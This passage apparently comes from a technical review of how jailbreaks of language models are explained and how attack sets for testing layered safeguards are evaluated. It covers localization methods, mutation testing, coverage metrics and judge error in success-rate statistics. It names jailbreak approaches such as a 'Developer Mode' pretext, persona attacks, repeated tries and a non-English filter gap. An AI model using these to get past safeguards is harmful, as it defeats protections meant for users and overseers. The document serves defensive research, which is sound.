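The sum covers every token the model could produce. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For each concept at each token of the jailbreak, LOCA estimates how much D would change if that concept had the strength it has in the plain request:

estimated change = (change in D per unit of the concept) × (strength in plain request − strength in jailbreak)

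Suppose adding one unit of a concept would lower D by 0.3, and the plain request has 2 more units of it at the matching token. The estimated change in D is then −0.6. LOCA makes the edit with the most negative estimate, recalculates the other estimates because one edit can alter the effect of the next, and repeats.

Kumar and Ahuja drew their tests from a collection of 10,800 attacks made with 35 jailbreak methods. They kept cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, LOCA restored refusal with about six changes on average when applied to the early layers, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. On a larger Gemma model, LOCA needed about nine changes and worked well only in later layers.

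In one example, a pretext about a special "Developer Mode" got the Llama model to answer a request about illegal firearms. Refusal was restored by two changes in the eleventh layer, which strengthened a concept associated with harmful requests and weakened one associated with harmless programming questions. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the pretext had hidden the danger and made the request resemble ordinary coding work.

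A model's ability to recognize harmful requests can fail separately from its ability to refuse them. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which the model internally represented the request as harmful in 90 percent of successful jailbreaks but still didn't refuse. More training in recognizing dangerous requests might do little to help such a model.

#### An explanation is not yet a repair

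LOCA resembles mutation-based fault localization and has the same weakness. A change can restore refusal by compensating for a fault elsewhere. When Kumar and Ahuja analyzed the firearms example in the third layer, they needed five changes instead of two, and the last one strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions. They suspect they misunderstood what that concept represents.

The "smallest" set therefore depends on the layer and the available concepts. LOCA also chooses the best next change at each step, which doesn't rule out a smaller set.

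The changes can't serve directly as a safeguard because LOCA copies them from the plain request, and a deployed system receives only the disguised version. LOCA can help a developer decide what to train or monitor, but the developer would still have to build a general repair and test it on other jailbreaks and on legitimate requests.

The main measure of success is also weak. Kumar and Ahuja count refusal as restored when the reply's first token matches that of the original refusal. This saves computation, but a reply can begin like a refusal and then give the harmful information. They acknowledge the problem and list a better measure as future work.

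#### Mapping the routes through a model

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to explain jailbreaks by mapping how a model's internal features influence one another. In their graphs, each point is a feature and each connection is weighted by the strength of the influence. They compared graphs from Llama-2-7B, an older model, for 30 pairs of prompts, each made up of one harmless prompt and one attack.

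Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Only a measure called path rerouting had a statistically significant relationship with success, with a correlation of 0.46. The overall difference between the graphs, the number of features the attack suppressed, and the number of new features it activated did not. To calculate path rerouting, the researchers multiplied the connection weights along each of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph, then averaged the relative changes in these products under attack. For example, a path whose product fell from 0.4 to 0.1 would have a change of 0.75.

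All four successful attacks moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Of the 11 attacks that did this, the four that succeeded had rerouting scores of at least 0.88, and the seven that failed had scores of at most 0.67. With only four successes, this gap could easily disappear in a larger sample.

A larger test with 500 pairs was inconclusive. The harmless and harmful prompts in each pair were about unrelated topics, so their graphs shared almost no features. The rerouting score was exactly zero for every pair, including the 42 in which the attack succeeded. Wagle and colleagues rightly treat this as a limit of the measure rather than evidence about how jailbreaks work.

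#### Why switching off features didn't help

Wagle and colleagues also tested whether the features they had found were causing the jailbreaks. For each of the four successful attacks, they switched off the three newly active features with the largest increases. None of the interventions restored refusal, although they claim in the abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness.

The researchers suggest that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, so that others compensate when a few are missing. That may be true, but the result has simpler explanations. The three features accounted for only about 15 percent of the new activity, and a very active feature may have little influence on the answer. The graphs also covered only the model's early layers, and the researchers' own analysis suggested that processing relevant to safety continues in later ones.

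LOCA's better results may be consistent with this failure. Kumar and Ahuja chose changes by their estimated effect on the reply, and could strengthen a missing concept as well as weaken an unwanted one. They also compared each jailbreak with a request that the same model had refused. Wagle and colleagues compared each attack with a harmless prompt, so they had no example of the safeguard working, and many of the differences they found could have come from the change of topic. The two groups also used different models, so only a test of both methods on the same jailbreaks could show which difference mattered.

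Even a perfect explanation of this kind would cover only the model. In the earlier Portuguese example, LOCA might show how the fictional pretext prevented a refusal, but it would give the same result whether or not the output filter handled Portuguese. Some filters are language models too, and a developer with their weights could try a similar analysis on them. The developer would then have an explanation of why each layer let the attack through, but would still have to decide which layer to change.

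## Mutation tests of whether an attack set is good enough

Every method of finding the faulty safeguard depends on the attack set. If a safeguard breaks but the break lets none of the attacks through, no analysis of the results will reveal it. Software engineers use mutation testing to check their tests for this problem.

### Killing mutants

The method goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). A set of tests kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. Otherwise the mutant survives, and the engineer looks for a new test that would kill it. The tests are adequate for a collection of mutants when they kill every mutant in it that any test could kill.

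mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that some test could kill

The denominator of this fraction excludes equivalent mutants, which always behave the same as the original program despite the change to their code. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of 1 does the same thing whether it runs while the counter is below 10 or while the counter is not equal to 10. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) proved that any automatic method of generating adequate tests would also have to decide whether two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Engineers therefore examine the surviving mutants by hand or accept a slightly inaccurate score.

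Mutation testing relies on two assumptions about real mistakes. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a faulty program is usually close to a correct one. The coupling effect is that tests which catch simple errors often also catch much more complex ones. Without the coupling effect, catching a plus sign swapped for a minus sign would be no evidence that the tests could catch more complex errors.

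Budd and colleagues proved a form of the coupling effect for decision tables, programs made of yes-or-no conditions and rules for which action to take in each case. If a set of tests uses every rule and kills every mutant with one altered condition, it also distinguishes the table from any other table with the same conditions and actions. For example, a table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has more than a million possible inputs but needs at most 400 tests.

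The proof requires that no two rules lead to the same actions, so that the output reveals which rule applied. Budd and colleagues give two tables without this property. The tables treat one input differently but agree on a set of tests that kills every mutant of the first table. A safeguard stack that returns the same refusal whichever layer blocks a request also lacks this property, so the proof doesn't cover it.

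### How well the score predicts the detection of real faults

Much of the support for the coupling effect comes from experiments with artificial faults. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) cites experiments by Offutt in which the vast majority of mutants with several changes were coupled to mutants with a single change. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites a study in which 73 percent of real faults were coupled to mutants. An engineer with a perfect mutation score could therefore still miss many of the other 27 percent. The competent programmer hypothesis has less support, and *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) describes the evidence for it as inconclusive.

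A higher mutation score doesn't always mean better tests. According to *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018), earlier research found that tests become much better at revealing faults only when their mutation score is high, so a rise from 30 to 40 percent may mean very little. Larger test sets also tend to kill more mutants and find more faults because they contain more tests. When Papadakis and colleagues compared test sets of the same size, they found only a weak link between mutants killed and faults found.

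In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated that research with more than 100,000 tests written by language models for 318 Java methods with known bugs. They ran 11 models, two in two modes, and compared each one's average mutation score with the share of bugs its tests detected. The correlation was 0.86, and still 0.70 to 0.83 when the test sets were the same size. But among test sets from a single model, the correlation was weak. Across models, a normalized version of the score had a correlation of only 0.49, which could be due to chance.

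If jailbreak tests behave similarly, a mutation score could help a tester choose between attack sets from very different sources, but a small difference between two similar sets would mean little. The sets should also be the same size. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) compares test sets of very different sizes, so it also reports mutants killed per test, a measure that would work for attacks too.

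How engineers make the mutants also matters. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, used 1,991 real Java bugs to check whether the tests that reveal a bug also kill mutants of the same code. The detection rate was 93 percent for mutants from a language model that had learned from real bugs, and 58 and 32 percent for mutants from two earlier methods. An attack set's mutation score could likewise depend heavily on how the developer weakened the safeguards.

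Mutation testing also requires tests that pass on the original program. Zhao and colleagues didn't use it on code that already contained the bug, because they would have had to discard the tests that exposed it. Similarly, an attack that already succeeds can't reveal that a safeguard has broken, because it would succeed either way. A mutation score made by weakening safeguards therefore measures how well an attack set would detect a new weakness, but it doesn't help explain a jailbreak that already works. To explain one, a developer has to strengthen layers instead, as in mutation-based fault localization.

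### Three safeguards and four attacks

Suppose a stack has three safeguards, A, B and C, and a tester has four attacks, all of which fail. A safeguard "catches" an attack if it would block that attack on its own. Only A catches attack 1, A and C catch attack 2, only B catches attack 3, and B and C catch attack 4. Each mutant is a copy of the stack with one safeguard switched off. The table also includes copies with two safeguards switched off.

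| Switched off | Attack 1 (A) | Attack 2 (A, C) | Attack 3 (B) | Attack 4 (B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| B | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| C | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A and B | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| A and C | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| B and C | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

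Switching off either A or B lets one attack through. Switching off C lets none through, because A still catches attack 2 and B still catches attack 4. The mutation score is therefore 2 of 3, and C could stop working without changing the results.

A fifth attack that only C catches would raise the score to 3 of 3. If no such attack exists, C is redundant as long as A and B work, and switching it off creates an equivalent mutant. The score for the original four attacks would then be 2 of 2. But failing to find such an attack doesn't prove that none exists, because nobody can try every possible request.

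#### Detecting a fault and locating it

A tester can detect a fault only if at least one result changes, and can locate it only if each possible fault changes a different set of results. In the example, the ASR rises from 0 to 25 percent whether A or B fails, so the tester can tell from it that one of them failed but not which. The list of successful attacks distinguishes the two faults, because attack 1 succeeds in one case and attack 3 in the other.

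*Empirical Evaluation of Mutation-based Test Prioritization Techniques* (2017) sets a stricter standard, requiring tests to distinguish every pair of mutants as well as kill each one. This adds nothing if the only possible faults are complete failures of single safeguards. An attack reveals such a failure only if no other safeguard catches that attack, so a set that detects every failure produces a different pattern of results for each.

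The standard matters when one fault can disable several safeguards. Suppose A and C use the same program to decode text, and that program breaks. Attack 1 succeeds whether A has failed alone or with C, so it detects both faults but doesn't distinguish them. Attack 2 succeeds only if both A and C have failed.

The tester also has to know which safeguards catch each attack. A developer can find out by running every safeguard separately on every attack. An outsider who sees attack 1 succeed for the first time can tell that something has changed, but not that it was safeguard A.

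### When overlap hides a broken safeguard

An attack gets through a strict stack only if every safeguard that catches it is off. Attacks 2 and 4 each have two safeguards against them, so neither can reveal the failure of just one safeguard. A set of only such attacks would score 0 of 3, no matter how many it contained.

Attacks that can reveal a particular failure can be rare. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried 720 unsafe-labelled prompts on the version with only an input filter. Of these, 188 could reveal only a failure of both the filter and the model's refusals, because either one would stop them. Only 5 got past the filter and were then refused by the model, so no others could show that the model alone had stopped refusing. A tester who picked 50 of the prompts at random would have about a 70 percent chance of missing all five, and the resulting set could not detect a complete loss of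 the model's refusals, even if it looked large and varied.

Switching off safeguards in pairs shows which failures the overlapping attacks can detect. In the example, switching off C alone has no effect, but switching it off when A is already off lets attack 2 through, which shows that C works as a backup. A developer should test a pair whenever one cause could disable both safeguards, such as a fault in a shared decoder, settings file or underlying model. Testing every combination soon takes many runs, since seven safeguards have 21 pairs and 35 groups of three.

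In ordinary programs, a second fault can also hide the first. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021) gives an example in which one line passes a value to the next, so a change to the second line can cancel a change to the first. Faults can't cancel this way in a stack whose safeguards only block, because switching off another safeguard never stops an attack. They might if one safeguard rewrites the prompt before passing it to the next.

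#### Changes that never reach the outcome

Self-driving cars also have overlapping protections. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, points out that these often absorb a fault before it causes a safety violation, which makes equivalent mutants harder to identify. Shin proposes separating weak kills, in which the mutant changes the car's steering or speed but not its safety, from strong kills, in which the mutant causes a safety violation.

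A developer with a log could do the same for safeguards. Suppose the layers run in the order A, B, C. If A fails, attack 2 continues to C. The attack still fails, but the log shows that C blocked it instead of A, so this is a weak kill. An outsider could see it too if each safeguard had its own refusal message.

Shin also suggests treating a mutant as equivalent if no test even weakly kills it. This rule would give the wrong answer in the example. A or B blocks each of the four attacks before it reaches C, so switching C off doesn't change the log. The developer would discard that mutant and report a score of 2 of 2, even if there were a fifth attack that only C catches.

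Shin's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It also warns that researchers have tested the coupling effect mainly in traditional software, not for failures that arise from interactions between a car's components. The same doubt applies to safeguards that act on one another's output.

### Mutation tests of AI agents

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applies the method to ten systems in which several AI agents share a task. One is a customer-service system with three agents. The first agent passes each request either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seat bookings. The system forbids the question-answering agent from changing seats. One mutant lacks the route to that agent, and another gives it permission to change seats.

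The researchers used 14 kinds of change, which could produce 1,873 mutants, and tested 1,084 of them in 29,601 runs. The agents all used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Because its behavior varies, the researchers ran each test three times and counted a mutant as killed if at least two runs differed from the original system's usual behavior. They used three definitions of a difference:

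- **Structure:** the agents use different tools, pass the task along different routes or trigger different restrictions.
- **Outcome:** the agents take different steps, or complete a task they previously refused, or the reverse.
- **Safety:** an agent successfully uses a tool that the original design forbids it to use.

The full test suite had a prompt for each of the 403 things the designs require or forbid, including one for every forbidden use of a tool. Three smaller suites represented common ways of testing. The first covered the agents closest to the start of the system, the second had one or two ordinary tasks per agent, and the third was a random tenth of the full suite. The table gives the mutation scores, with the number of mutants that count under each definition.

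| Test suite | Structure (983) | Outcome (1,010) | Safety (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents near the start | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Ordinary tasks | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random tenth | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full suite | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The smaller suites caught only 40 to 56 percent of the safety-relevant mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that an agent seldom takes a forbidden action unless someone asks it to, so tests made of ordinary tasks can easily miss a relaxed restriction. This is a good reason to aim at least one attack at each safeguard.

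#### Why the full suite scored perfectly

The full suite's score is perfect by construction, so it isn't evidence that the suite would catch every fault. The researchers wrote the suite's prompts from the same list of requirements that the mutants alter, and they counted a mutant as killable only if one of those prompts detected it. They acknowledge this limitation and use the suite only as a reference.

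Under the structure definition, this rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants. If they counted as misses, the full suite would score 91 percent. Some of the 101 are probably equivalent, but others may be real faults that the suite can't detect. Separating them would take a manual check or an independent set of tests. An attack set would have the same problem if a developer wrote one attack for each known filter rule and then scored the set by deleting those rules. The set could score perfectly without testing for any weakness the developer hadn't thought of.

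The gap between the suites is also hard to interpret because they differ so much in size. The random tenth of the prompts caught 40 percent of the safety mutants. Comparing each of the other two suites with a random suite of the same size would show how much of its advantage came from choosing the right prompts.

The smaller suites most often missed mutants that removed a restriction, catching only 19 to 28 percent of them under the outcome definition. But in this experiment, removing a restriction didn't give the agent permission to use the tool, so none of these mutants could cause a forbidden action. All 177 safety mutants either turned a restriction into a permission or redirected a permission to a forbidden tool.

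Random variation can also produce false kills. Suppose a test gives an unusual result in 20 percent of runs even when nothing has changed. At least two of three runs will be unusual about 10 percent of the time, and a suite of ten such tests will "kill" an unchanged copy of the system about 67 percent of the time. A developer can measure the false-kill rate by including unchanged copies among the mutants.

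### Mutation tests of rules and refusals

Ordinary code gives the same result each time, which makes kills easier to interpret. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a program that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before passing them to outside services. They switched off five protections, one at a time, and ran the same 43 tests on each version.

| Protection switched off | Tests that failed |
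|---|---|
| Removing information the service doesn't need | 2 |
| Excluding services that don't meet the rules | 15 |
| Refusing unauthorized actions | 4 |
| Stopping when the outcome of an action is unclear | 3 |
| Remembering completed actions | 2 |

The tests detected all five mutants, but Waghmare and Sufi write that such a small set "cannot establish mutation adequacy." They chose the five themselves, and each disables a whole protection, which is easier to detect than a subtle flaw. Two of the mutants each made two tests fail, so the developer would have to look at which tests failed, not just how many, to tell them apart.

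*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) reported a worse result from a much larger set of mutants. It tested a program that checks the evidence behind published claims and refuses anything that fails its checks. The program could refuse in 112 places. Hill deleted these refusals one at a time, and for 75 of them every test still passed, which gives a mutation score of 33 percent.

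Hill then repaired four known defects and added tests for them. The repairs raised the number of refusals to 119, and the tests now covered 39 of them, but still only 37 of the original 112. When Hill wrote tests aimed at the individual refusals, the score rose to 112 of 119. Some of that improvement was guaranteed because the new tests targeted the mutants that had survived, and this is one person's study of a single program. But it shows how tests based on past failures can leave most of a system's refusals unchecked, which is a risk for attack sets made from old jailbreaks.

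Hill also found that one of the scoring tools had returned a perfect 1.000 without measuring anything. So before trusting a high score, a developer should include a mutant that the attack set is known to miss and check that the tool reports it as a survivor.

### What an outsider can do instead

All these experimenters could change the system they were testing. An outsider can't switch off a company's hidden safeguards, so they can't calculate an attack set's mutation score on that company's product.

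The outsider can't work out the score from the attack results either, because the same results are compatible with every possible score. In the earlier example, the outsider sees four failed attacks, and the score is 2 of 3. The outsider would see the same four failures if C caught all four attacks and A and B caught none, but the score would be 1 of 3. It would be 0 of 3 if every safeguard caught every attack, and 3 of 3 if A, B and C were each the only safeguard to catch one of them.

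Google's API is a partial exception because it has adjustable filters, so a customer can run the same attacks with a filter on and then off. That would show whether the attack set can detect the loss of that filter, but not whether it can detect the loss of the model's refusals or of the protections that are always on.

#### Building a replica

A tester can build a similar stack from openly available filters and models, then switch off its parts. This is an easy way to find attacks that can't help identify a failed safeguard, either because they always succeed or because several safeguards always catch them.

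But the resulting score applies only to the replica. The real product may have different thresholds, a different order of layers or a rule that lets some responses skip a filter. Even if every attack has the same result on both systems, different safeguards may be responsible. Waghmare and Sufi's study has a similar limitation because it used scripted requests and simulated services, with no language model. This setup let them control every fault precisely, but they don't claim their results would hold for real agents.

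Several replicas with different filters, models and orderings would be better than one. If an attack set missed the same kind of failure on all of them, the tester would have good reason to add attacks. A high score on every replica would be encouraging, but the real stack could still differ from all of them.

#### Asking the developer for mutants

The developer can make mutants of the real system and let outsiders attack them. Government testers have already worked with versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that had some safeguards switched off. The developer could use such versions to measure an attack set properly, in a blind test like the one proposed earlier for the Four-Checkpoint method, and include some unchanged copies to check for false alarms.

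The mutants should include small faults, such as a slightly raised threshold, a deleted rule, a removed language or a filter that some responses skip. If weakening a safeguard only makes it block less, any attack that gets through the weakened version will also get through when the safeguard is off. An attack set that detects a small fault will therefore also detect a complete failure. The reverse isn't true, since an attack in English could reveal that a filter is off but not that it has stopped recognizing Portuguese.

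Small faults in refusal training are harder to make, because the developer may have to train another version of the model, which could differ in other ways. The developer could also choose faults that are easy to find. Having an independent evaluator choose the faults, preferably using records of real failures, could reduce this risk. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) makes the general point that killing a mutant is worthwhile only if the mutant is coupled to real faults.

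#### Repeating the same attacks over time

An outsider with no help from the company can still run a fixed attack set at regular intervals. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into permanent tests, so a developer notices if an old weakness returns. Each product update is in effect a possible mutant, though the tester doesn't know what changed, or whether anything did.

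The tester should keep the result of every attack, not just the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose 5 of 100 attacks succeed in January and 5 succeed in February, but three of the February successes are new. The ASR is still 5%, but if each attack normally gives the same result when repeated, the product has probably changed. The set needs attacks that currently fail, to detect new weaknesses, and attacks that currently succeed, to detect repairs.

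This method can detect a change but can rarely show which layer changed. An old attack may start working because a filter has become weaker, or because a new version of the model understands disguised requests better. An attack may stop working because the company has blocked that exact wording, while similar requests still succeed. If the company announces a change to one safeguard, and nothing else changed at the same time, the tester has a better chance of connecting the change in results to a layer.

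Unchanged results are even harder to interpret, since either the safeguards are the same or the attacks don't reveal the difference. Waghmare and Sufi found an extreme case in their own software, which approved a replacement service if it passed every test case, and so also approved a service that had no test cases. An attack set in which at least two safeguards catch every attack isn't much better, because any one of those safeguards could fail and every attack would still be blocked.

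## Coverage, judging errors and random variation in attack sets

One group of attacks can succeed more often than another even when the safeguard it targets is no weaker. The groups may differ in the dangers they cover, how closely they resemble the attacks used to develop the safeguards, the number of tries, or how well the judge grades the responses. Researchers have measured several of these effects, and some are large enough to create a difference in success rates on their own.

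### What an attack set covers

Someone has to break the safeguards before a mutation score can be calculated. Coverage, the share of a program that its tests run, takes less work to measure. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an equivalent for language models that measures coverage of patterns in the model's activations.

The method starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts. The researchers run the model on them and record its activations in four middle layers. They then find the 64 directions along which these activations vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis, and treat each direction as a safety concept. A prompt x gets this score on concept j:

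fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the prompt's activation, μ is the average activation over the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of concepts on which at least one prompt in the attack set scores above 5. If this happens for 40 of the 64 concepts, the set's coverage is 62.5 percent. Other measures count pairs of concepts that are active together, or clusters of similar prompts that the set reaches.

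To validate the measures, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful prompts. A good measure should rise little for paraphrases and harmless prompts, and most for successful jailbreaks. The table gives the average change for three open models on one prompt collection, along with the same figures for older measures that count active neurons.

| Prompts added | RACC coverage | Neuron coverage |
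|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

RACC is clearly better at ignoring harmless prompts, but its response to jailbreaks is less certain. In a test of different settings on Vicuna, jailbreaks raised five of the six measures less than ordinary harmful prompts did under the default settings, on both prompt collections. Wei and colleagues nevertheless report that the expected pattern held.

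The score also depends on the calibration set. Coverage was 25 percent lower when the attack set and the calibration prompts dealt with different kinds of harm than when they dealt with the same kinds. A low score may therefore mean that the calibration set, rather than the attack set, left out a danger. A high score doesn't guarantee that the prompts are dangerous. In one example, the prompt that activated the most pairs of concepts was a harmless question about protecting user data from hackers.

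RACC needs a white-box model, meaning one whose activations the tester can read. Commercial APIs don't provide activations, and Wei and colleagues tested only open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. An outsider could measure an attack set's coverage on an open model, but a commercial model may represent the same prompts differently.

Even full coverage wouldn't show that an attack set tests every safeguard. RACC measures only what happens inside the model, so it gives no information about separate filters. A set could activate all 64 concepts and still have a mutation score of zero if at least two safeguards caught each attack.

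### How researchers choose the attacks

Testing every attack against every safeguard takes a lot of resources, so researchers usually select a few attacks. In CASCADE, Luo and Han chose five of 19 attacks according to how well they worked on models with no added defenses. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks suited to a particular defense, but argue that choosing attacks to beat particular defenses would look like cherry-picking.

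The choice of attack can greatly change how effective a filter appears. Suppose attack A reaches 90 percent of the goals without a filter and 9 percent with one, while attack B reaches 40 percent either way. A researcher who keeps the attack that works best on the undefended model will choose A and conclude that the filter stops nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, even though it has no effect on B.

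Luo and Han also dropped attacks that give the model a persona, because these did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. But they compared the defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where the best persona attack had succeeded on 99 and 64 percent of the goals, respectively. Dropping persona attacks makes sense for protecting newer models, but the comparison doesn't show how well the defenses would have stopped them on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

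#### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Safeguards may do better on prompts that resemble their training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points. The gaps published for eight of the other models ranged from 6.5 to 45.6 points.

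These figures measure accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts together. About 38 percent of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7 percent of the new ones. A guard that lets most prompts through will therefore have lower accuracy on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, passed 97 percent of all harmless prompts and caught 22 percent of all harmful ones. If those rates had held in both sets, its accuracy would have fallen from 51 to 27 percent. The reported fall was from 51 to 25 percent, so nearly all of it could come from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set.

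The mixture doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result. The published totals imply that it caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts but only 29 to 36 percent of the harmful new ones.

Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the new prompts also differ in style. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research, while the public ones are often openly harmful. Young also wrote the new prompts for the study and may have favored styles expected to work. A fairer test of familiarity would compare old and new prompts written in the same style.

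Training coverage can affect comparisons between safeguards. If developers have trained a system on many examples of scrambled wording but few of unusual output formats, attacks that scramble wording will succeed less often than attacks that request unusual formats. The Four-Checkpoint study found this pattern, and the difference in training could explain part of it whether or not the systems have separate input and output filters.

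### Comparing like with like

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can have the same name but measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing them. The quantities researchers want to estimate must be comparable, and each ASR must measure its quantity accurately. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would judge two treatments by comparing two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other.

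One criticized comparison gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 89 percent for one jailbreak method and 31 percent for another, both on a Llama 2 model. The first method generated 392 responses per goal and counted the goal as reached if the best one succeeded, while the second generated only one response. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

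Extra tries can even make a jailbreak technique look unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each undisguised request 50 times to another Llama 2 model, set to give highly random responses, and achieved 83 percent of the goals. An earlier study had achieved 31 percent with one try at the same requests. Its best jailbreak method had achieved 88 percent with about 50 tries, though with a different judge.

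Two groups of attack prompts can have the same ASR with one try per prompt but different ASRs with more tries. Suppose a fifth of the prompts in one group always work and the rest never do. The ASR is 20 percent however many tries the tester allows. If every prompt in a second group works a fifth of the time, the ASR is also 20 percent with one try, but 89 percent with ten. A tester could therefore judge two safeguards to be equal or very different depending on the number of tries allowed, and should report results for several numbers of tries.

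Luo and Han therefore compare attacks only within groups that have the same budget. When plain requests got eighty tries instead of five, the average over six models rose from 22.7 to 36.8 percent, a smaller rise than they found on Vicuna.

The definition of success has to match too. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the response both breaks the safety policy and addresses the harmful request. Its formula uses one attack prompt per goal, while Luo and Han's allows many tries. If an output filter's ASR comes from one of these studies and an input filter's from the other, a tester can't conclude that the filter with the higher rate is weaker.

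The goals in an attack set must be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test a ban on political activities. An answer to one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. If one attack group contains more borderline or allowed prompts than another, it will have a higher ASR without any safeguard failing.

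Dhahbi and Thimmaraju gave every prompt the same budget when they compared commercial models, but the requested content differed between some attack groups.

### Errors by the judge

Recent measurements of judges vary widely. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three automated judges with human labels on 300 conversations. Their F1 scores, which penalize both misses and false alarms, were 86, 66 and 62 percent. The study estimates that its judge wrongly flags about 12 percent of harmless responses and misses about 15 percent of harmful ones. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, two recent judges gave attack success rates about 30 percent apart on each of two models.

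A judge and human reviewers can report similar totals while disagreeing on many individual responses. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), human reviewers labelled 136 of 300 responses unsafe, and the judge labelled 150 unsafe. They disagreed on at least 14 responses and possibly many more, because harmful responses the judge missed and harmless ones it flagged partly cancel out in the totals.

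Luo and Han compared four judges with their own labels. The best judge was right on 82 percent of responses from undefended models and 90 percent of those from defended ones. This difference may come from the choice of experiments rather than from defenses making responses easier to judge. The researchers deliberately included four experiments with questionable automated labels, and the published percentages fit samples of 350 undefended and 150 defended responses, which suggests that all four of those experiments were in the undefended group.

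Repeated tries also increase the chance of a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 12 percent of harmless responses and its errors are independent, ten harmless responses have a 72 percent chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that attacks which generate many responses may gain an advantage this way.

#### A false gap between two safeguards

A judge's errors are most misleading when they differ between the groups being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give this relation for one try per goal:

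measured ASR = c × s + w × (1 − s)

Here s is the true success rate, c is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and w is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The measured ASRs are 46 and 60 percent because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems.

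The same thing can happen with safeguards. Suppose a tester sends 200 attacks aimed at the input filter and 200 aimed at the output filter, and 60 in each group really succeed. The first group produces ordinary prose, while the second produces technical-looking lists, which the judge tends to label harmful.

| | Input-filter attacks | Output-filter attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 60 | 60 |
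| Harmful responses flagged | 48 (80%) | 57 (95%) |
| Harmless responses | 140 | 140 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 7 (5%) | 49 (35%) |
| Measured ASR | 27.5% | 53% |
| True success rate | 30% | 30% |

The output filter looks almost twice as weak as the input filter, although both groups of attacks succeeded equally often. An error rate of 35 percent is plausible, since the automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark had a slightly higher error rate on safe responses.

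Judges' errors also appear to depend on the kind of response. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error on other models. They also cite research showing that judges can mistake a confused model's invented answers for successful jailbreaks. An attack that confuses the model could therefore seem to have beaten a safeguard.

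If the tester knows the judge's error rates for each group, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

s = (measured ASR − w) / (c − w)

This gives (27.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 30 percent, for the first group, and (53 − 35) / (95 − 35), also 30 percent, for the second. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. If the 35 percent came from 50 human-labelled responses, the true figure could easily be from 22 to 48 percent, which would put the second group's corrected success rate between 42 and 11 percent. The tester would need several hundred labels per group to rule out a modest difference.

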